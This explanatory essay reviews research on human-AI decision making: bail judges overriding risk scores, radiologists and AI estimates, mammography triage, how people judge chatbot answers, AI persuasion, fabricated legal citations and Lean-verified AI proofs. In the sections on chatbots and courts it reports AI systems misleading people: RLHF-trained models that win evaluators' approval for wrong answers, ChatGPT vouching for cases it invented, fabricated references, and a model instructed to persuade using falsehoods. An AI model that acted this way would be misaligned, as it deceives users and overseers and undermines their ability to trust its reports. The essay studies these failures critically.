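A judge may override the points system only because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, without disagreeing about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the system at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared that group's misconduct with what they would expect from the 80% with the lowest scores.

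The other problem is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges let them estimate what misconduct would be if everyone below a given score went free. Without the rota, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the system, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

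With it, the estimate was 90%. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had released the same number of people by score, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, with a standard error of 14 points. About 15.9% of released defendants missed a court date or faced a new arrest. The estimate for releasing everybody was 14.7%, which would mean that the judges tended to detain people who were less risky than those they released. That gap is only a little larger than its margin of error, so I would treat it as weak evidence.

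The main result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The points system was also a fairly modest benchmark. When the researchers compared judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

### The judges who beat the score

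About 10% of the judges did better than the points system. The data were too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers put every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the system in one group and everyone else in another. They call the second group high-skill, though it probably includes some judges who did worse than the system.

The two groups overrode the system about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the system used. A judge's years of experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group she was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, and it may be a coincidence.

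The groups differed in how they used facts the system did not use. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people about whom a pretrial officer had recorded a serious concern, which does predict misconduct. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often required addiction treatment or pretrial supervision. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they decide on cash bail, the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's ability to pay.

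The weaker judges also overreacted to other defendants' crimes. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In Meehl's terms, the weaker judges treated an out-of-state address or somebody else's crime as a broken leg, meaning a fact that justifies overruling the score.

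A chief judge who wanted to leave discretion only to the judges who use it well could not identify them by watching them work, because they override the score about as often as their colleagues. She would need records of what released defendants did afterwards, over thousands of cases assigned almost at random. Such records predict a judge's later results somewhat, since judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after a correction for noise.

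Bail judges have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A judge who detains a harmless person never finds out, and if someone she released commits a crime, another judge usually hears the new case.

Public pressure seems to make judges defer more to recommendations without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed in the meantime.

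Letting the points system decide would have drawbacks that these figures don't measure. An arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime, and a score that predicts arrests will reflect whom the police choose to arrest. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly than the points system did. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so taking away every judge's discretion would remove some of the fairest decisions along with the many bad ones.

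### Radiologists who could see the AI's estimate

Bail judges decide quickly and get little feedback, so trained specialists might do better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or together with an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI system, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

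Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers defined the right answers by averaging the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who saw both the X-rays and the histories. The study treated this panel as the final arbiter, so "accurate" here means in agreement with it. Several other ways of defining the right answer gave similar results.

The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and became no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI lacked, did help them, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the panel's verdicts by 4%.

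The gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's estimate helped when it showed a high probability that nothing was wrong, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the estimate was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form,

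log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds of disease. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own (d = 1), and counts only what the AI's output adds to what she already knew. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was smaller than d). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

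An example with invented numbers shows the harm in the second mistake. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers the patient's history, and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 3, a 40% chance. The AI has detected the same shadow, and its output would double the odds for someone who had not seen the image. She has already counted the shadow, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats the output as new evidence, she moves to 4 to 3, or 57%, and reports a disease that is probably not there.

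Counting the same evidence twice can take an expert past the right answer. Giving the AI too little weight could not do this by itself, because she would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. The experts here make the same mistake that Bokros warned of in laypeople who add their own evidence to an expert's opinion.

Given these mistakes, the researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist who can see the estimate, though many more would if radiologists learned to combine it properly with their own reading. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output before the experiment, and people who had worked with one system for years might do better. However, about 60% of the radiologists had already used other AI tools in radiology.

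The result fits earlier findings. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, as one would expect from the override condition. The systems in those experiments are now old, and AI has improved much faster than people have, so it will now be better than people at more tasks.

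### Dividing the cases in advance

If people combine evidence badly, one answer is to decide beforehand which cases they should handle. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to do this and tested it on fact-checking. Online volunteers judged whether statements were true or false, with or without seeing an estimate from an AI system based on GPT-4o.

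Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that its probabilities are calibrated. If the system decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing the estimate *x*. The designer can measure V(x) in a first experiment, then automate the cases where the system's own accuracy is higher and give the rest to people. Suppose, for instance, that people are right 90% of the time when they see an estimate of 0.97, and 70% of the time when they see one of 0.55. The system alone would be right 97% and 55% of the time, so it should decide the first kind of case and leave the second to people. (These percentages are invented.)

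The designer only needs to know how often people go wrong at each value of *x*, not why. A second experiment tested five ways of organising the work, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the method's prediction.

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people was more accurate than full automation. Showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference in the uncertain cases. When the AI was confident, people paid too little attention to its estimate, mostly because they were too sure of their own information. In the radiology study, the researchers had attributed this to radiologists underrating the AI, so the cause may vary by task.

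Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. This is another case of the override condition, since a checker can add less to a better system. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it came from. It may not apply to specialists, because it is based on ordinary volunteers checking statements whose truth the researchers could look up in a database.

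### A fixed rule in breast screening

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, changed the normal practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. In its AI group, according to Lund University, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read each image. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. No one had to decide case by case whether to trust the score when allocating readers, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

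Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for the radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Cutting 44% from two readings leaves about 1.12 readings per examination, so roughly one mammogram in eight must have had a second reader. A second reader helps most with high-risk images, because the first reader is more likely to have missed a cancer in them. The rule concentrates checking where *a*, in the override condition, is low.

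The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on almost 106,000 women, whom the trial assigned at random to the two kinds of screening:

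| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than ordinary screening, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers, and it did. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although some news coverage suggested that it did.

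The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found nearly 80 more cancers with AI than without (about 340 against 260), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and it will take longer follow-up to tell them apart.

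Even on a cautious reading, the rule saved specialists a lot of time without a measurable loss of safety. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of marking the images. It also didn't test letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself. A radiologist remained the final arbiter for every woman, and the follow-up on interval cancers served as the audit.

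### When a doctor and a system disagree

Many medical decisions, unlike the question of whether a mammogram shows a cancer, have no single right answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) defends doctors' discretion with an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease, and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines don't settle the question, and the patient is stable and afraid of the drugs after a bad experience with them.

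Some ethicists would tell Dr Parker to defer to the system. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor who takes her duties as a knower seriously will align her verdict with a superior system's, although they worry that this would undermine patient-centred medicine. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens think it is reasonable to defer, because developers have probably trained and validated the system on the opinions of several experts.

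Pozzi and colleagues reply that people often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI. That may be true of many products, but it is a weak general defence of discretion because it fails for any system that does well in proper tests. Their better argument is that accuracy is only one of the things that matter. Dr Parker can consider what the patient tells her about past illnesses and current fears, much of which is never entered into the system. She can also explain her reasons to the patient and answer for them.

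Official guidance mostly protects the power to overrule. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have made similar recommendations. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules leave doctors without guidance on when to use this power. They mention the 2015 roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. This is a single case from outside medicine, and they acknowledge that there is little documentation of patients being harmed because a doctor overruled a correct AI system. The bail study is better evidence for their point, since it covers thousands of decisions by people who could overrule but had no instructions on when to do so.

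In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a more definite procedure, which they call the rule of disagreement. If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, a second doctor must give an opinion. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and a machine cannot.

How well this works depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the two doctors and the system make independent errors on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the second doctor's answer is final whenever the first doctor and the system disagree. If each is right 80% of the time, the rule gives the right answer in about 90% of cases, which is better than any of them alone. Now suppose the system is right 90% of the time and each doctor 70%, like the system and the pharmacist in the track-record example. In 1,000 cases, the first doctor and the system disagree in 340. The system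 is right in 270 of these and the second doctor in 238. The rule is then right in 86.8% of all cases, which is much better than either doctor alone but worse than always deferring to the system. To improve on the system, the second doctor would have to be right in more than 79% of the disagreements.

The rule also doesn't catch shared mistakes. In the second example, the doctor and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis in 30 cases, so nobody asks for another opinion. Pozzi and colleagues make two practical objections. A patient with a clot may not be able to wait for a second doctor, and that doctor may suggest a third treatment instead of settling the disagreement. Kempt and Nagel's rule at least specifies who decides next, and a hospital could make the second doctor's decision final.

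Pozzi and colleagues doubt that a doctor must always resolve a disagreement with a system by deciding which of them is the authority. The disagreement may instead prompt the doctor to reconsider. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which lies between her plan and the system's. Such a compromise is sensible where treatment comes in degrees and she can adjust it later, but it isn't available to a bail judge, who has to either release the defendant or detain him. A compromise can also be worse than either option, for instance if the short course creates some risk of bleeding without protecting the patient enough against the clot.

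Their example combines two kinds of question that are better kept apart. Whether there is a clot in the lung and how likely the patient is to bleed on a given dose are questions of fact, and the override condition applies to them. If the system has the better record on them, Dr Parker needs something like a broken leg, a relevant fact that the system lacks, to justify departing from it. How much risk of bleeding is worth accepting to avoid a worse clot depends on what the patient wants, so a record of correct diagnoses cannot settle it. Discretion is easiest to defend on this last question, and on the factual ones when the doctor knows such a fact.

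To find out whether its doctors' overrides help, a hospital would have to record the system's recommendation, the doctor's decision, her reason for any override, and the patient's outcome. Its data would still have the same gap as the bail researchers' data, because if Dr Parker withholds the drug, nobody will see how her patient would have done on it.

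## Chatbot answers and the people who must judge them

Bail judges and radiologists know their fields, but most people ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. They often have to judge the reply by how it reads.

### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge chatbot answers. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The three models used are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions.

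The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the researchers used the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They compared users with models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the users scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

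If the ratings of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these scores imply that a user who doubts 20% of the correct answers would doubt only about 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who could see the model's internal confidence, and who doubted the same share of correct answers, would doubt about 54% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. With the fallback assumed for the override condition, a user needs a ratio of 5.4 to improve on a system that is right 90% of the time.

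Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so they would have done slightly better by keeping the model's answers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

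The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. This selection probably exaggerates how much people overrate chatbots in everyday use. Whether it also exaggerates people's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is less clear.

### What each cue is worth

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models introduce their answers with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and people trusted the confident versions much more. This helps only if the wording matches the model's chance of being right. When the researchers looked only at responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because they knew which answers to doubt but had no better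 answers to replace them with.

People also trusted explanations of around 100 words more than a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence, but the extra length did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, which is no real difference.

Even if a model reports its confidence honestly, users may not be able to tell which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration, how well confidence matches accuracy overall, from discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. In the studies the paper reviews, the AUC of models' confidence, a measure of discrimination,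 was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

Consistency is one of the better cues to whether an answer is correct. Semantic entropy measures it by sampling a model's answers to the same question several times, grouping them by meaning, and calculating how much they vary. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUC of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of models and tasks. A user can do something similar by asking again in a fresh conversation, but chatbots normally show one answer at a time, so she has to think to do this. She will also miss errors that the model repeats every time.

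A citation is useful mainly to a reader who follows it, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, mentions a test in which a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature, and 44.5% of its references were fabricated.

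### Reading an explanation or reading the source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI system's answers. They gave 162 people tables of facts that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and a third read an explanation by a language model.

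The published averages allow an estimate of how many errors each group caught, and how many correct entries it falsely flagged:

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct entries falsely flagged | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Seconds per judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

All three groups did better than the 70% accuracy they would have had by accepting every entry. The differences in overall accuracy between the groups were too small to be statistically reliable, but the groups differed greatly in how many errors they caught. People who read an AI explanation missed most of the errors and trusted the system that had produced the entries more than the other groups did.

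This may be partly because the researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong. A model told to argue both sides might mislead people less.

The ranking also depends on how accurate the system is. If only 5% of the entries had been wrong, and each group had still caught the same share of wrong entries and falsely flagged the same share of correct ones, the people with the whole article would have been right about 90% of the time and those with three paragraphs about 84%. Accepting every entry would have been right 95% of the time, which is better than both groups and roughly the same as the group with AI explanations. These figures count every false flag as a mistake, but someone who doubts an entry can look it up again, so a false flag may only waste time.

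Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material, so these results describe people who looked at it. Outside an experiment, many people might not open it at all.

### Learning from experience

People might learn which chatbots to trust by using them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 123 psychology students, who answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's answer,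 right or wrong.

By then, 95% of the students whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. The students had paid some attention to the adviser's record, but most still followed one that had been wrong all four times. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions on which the students felt unsure, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. On these last questions, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

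Without feedback, people did not follow a consistently correct model more often than a consistently wrong one. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who had learned the right answers followed the correct model 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. People who had not learned them followed the correct model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things, so people might notice an ordinary chatbot's wrong answers more often.

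This is a problem for the pharmacist from the earlier examples, who seldom finds out whether a warning about two drugs was correct. If she relies on her impressions of the system, she may become more confident in it without getting better at judging it. A hospital can give her the feedback she lacks by comparing the system's warnings with laboratory results.

### Lie detection and epistemic vigilance

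People are not much better at judging each other. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies but also took 39% of the true statements for lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, only about 12% of the statements they doubted would be lies, barely more than the 10% among all statements.

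In *Against Credibility* (2012), the philosopher Joseph Shieber used evidence of this kind against Fricker's view that hearers must monitor speakers. He argued that if people monitor so badly, either they are not entitled to believe most of what they have learned from others, or something other than monitoring entitles them to believe it.

Dan Sperber and colleagues offer a reply in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), their term for the ways people protect themselves against misinformation. People ask whether a claim fits what they already know, and they remember who has misled them before. Sperber and colleagues don't think this vigilance depends mainly on reading faces and voices. Hee Sun Park and colleagues' *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002) supports this view. When the researchers asked students how they had discovered a lie, most described information from other people, physical evidence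 or a confession. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time.

The reply defends vigilance by giving up most of the cues Fricker's hearer listens for. It also suggests that confident speech was informative partly because speakers risked their reputations if they were confidently wrong, and so had a reason not to sound surer than they were.

Kubsch argues that preference training teaches models to sound confident and fluent whether or not they are right, and that models have no personal reputation to lose. Marchal and colleagues also note that models can sound authoritative even when they are making things up. The psychologist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are hard to fool. Kubsch agrees when the speaker is human, but thinks the argument fails for chatbots because readers still respond to the usual signs of competence even though those signs no longer indicate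 it.

The available evidence mostly supports him, although "lost" is a little strong, since an AUC of 0.59 is better than guessing. It is harder to show that training is the cause. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that explanations may also sound sure because a model tends to continue with text that fits the answer it has already given. The most direct test is Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compared models before and after training on human approval. On reading questions and programming tasks, the training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate, and evaluators approved more of their wrong answers.

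Chatbots have reputations as products, and a company whose chatbot is often wrong may lose customers. But a product's reputation covers millions of answers and is little guide to whether a particular one is right. It can better support a general rule of deferring to the chatbot on some kinds of question.

Kubsch wants readers to check the content of an answer against what they know. Suppose a student asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and a chatbot replies that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. The explanation uses correct terms but is wrong, because the ball gets this energy back as it falls. A student who remembers this can reject the answer, however expert it sounds. One who doesn't should leave the question open, or consult a teacher or a textbook.

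The student could also ask a second model, and then a third to check the second. Kubsch objects that this leads to a regress of arbiters, in which relying on the last model unexamined is as unwarranted as relying on the first. This objection goes too far, because if the second model has a good, measured record of catching this kind of mistake, the student has a reason to stop there even if she can't assess its verdict herself.

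### When the chatbot is trying to persuade

Conversation can make judging harder. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

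The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did.

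The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Citing many specific facts may be a reasonable sign of expertise in a human speaker, who has to learn them first, but a language model can produce them in any quantity.

Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence over a neutral chat, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who stayed in the policy chats for about 14 minutes, and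 strangers online may not stay that long.

Deferring to AI as a general rule would not protect a listener from such a system, and neither would judging each claim by how convincing it sounds. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy persuasive AI than on its audiences. A listener can still protect herself by looking up the claims that matter outside the conversation.

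### Invented citations in court

A lawyer can check in a legal database whether a court case exists within a minute or two. The database answers this question well enough that hardly anyone would want a further arbiter. Courts nevertheless keep receiving documents that cite cases invented by AI.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that he could find the case in the main legal databases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases worldwide. He had recorded about 120 by May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. Many of them involve people representing themselves.

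Penalties have become heavier. In May 2025, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 in *Lacey v. State Farm*. He had found their brief persuasive until he looked up some of the decisions it cited. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, because she thought fines were not deterring people.

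Lawyers may skip checking a chatbot's citations because most of the ones they look up turn out to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes up one citation in 50. A brief with 30 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. But if exactly one of the 30 is fake, a lawyer who checks three at random has only a 10% chance of finding it, and she will probably trust the chatbot more afterward. Checking all 30 would take an hour at two minutes each.

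Having an AI system at hand may also make people less likely to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts less often and did worse. In another, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong.

Errors can also go unchecked when work passes between people, because each can assume that someone else has checked it. In *Lacey*, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who didn't know where the citations came from and didn't check them. In an English case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research.

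Some people check a chatbot's answers with the wrong tool. Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases in its database, and he asked the chatbot to confirm its own answers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer had ChatGPT edit a brief, used other AI programs to look for mistakes, and filed it without reading the result. The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and fined him $10,000.

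Searching a database for a cited case shows only whether the case exists. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found that specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. To catch this mistake, a lawyer has to read the case, which takes much longer than searching for its name.

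## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked by a small program

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers on 372 open problems, almost all written by an unreleased AI model. Nobody could read them all quickly, and some were hard to understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. But many results also came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

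Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results relied on ordinary written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. It withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. These counts are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since hardly anyone had had time to look for them.

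One of the best-tested results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared six weeks later implies the same result. By contrast, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) would be undermined by a mistake in either of two other new results it relies on, which came from the same release and were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

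In September, OpenAI had made a separate claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its agents had produced a proof, with a Lean version, that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, allows such a force. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a stronger result with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

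### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant. Its user writes a formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's notation, and a proof term, an expression that encodes the whole proof. A small program called the kernel works out what the term proves and accepts the term only if that matches the statement.

Take the earlier example of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. In Lean it could look like this:

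```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that there are natural numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The second line supplies the two numbers and three small proofs. The words "by decide" make Lean build a proof by calculation, and "rfl" means that both sides of an equation evaluate to the same value.

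The kernel puts 83 in place of *a* and 97 in place of *b*. It checks that the first small proof establishes 1 < 83 and the second 1 < 97. Then it multiplies 83 by 97, gets 8,051, and accepts the theorem. If the author had typed 87 instead of 83, the product would have been 8,439 and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

For a theorem about every number, the proof term is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that the theorem holds for that number. The kernel checks the function against a fixed set of logical rules, so it doesn't have to try the numbers one by one.

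### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

The kernel's result doesn't depend on who found 83 and 97, or how. An AI system may try thousands of bad ideas first, and the larger part of Lean that helps people write proofs may have bugs. If either produces an invalid term, the kernel should reject it. A reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel, which is far smaller than many of the proofs it checks.

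The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme test of this approach. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. He conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Other people therefore could not rely on his understanding of the proof as a reason to accept it.

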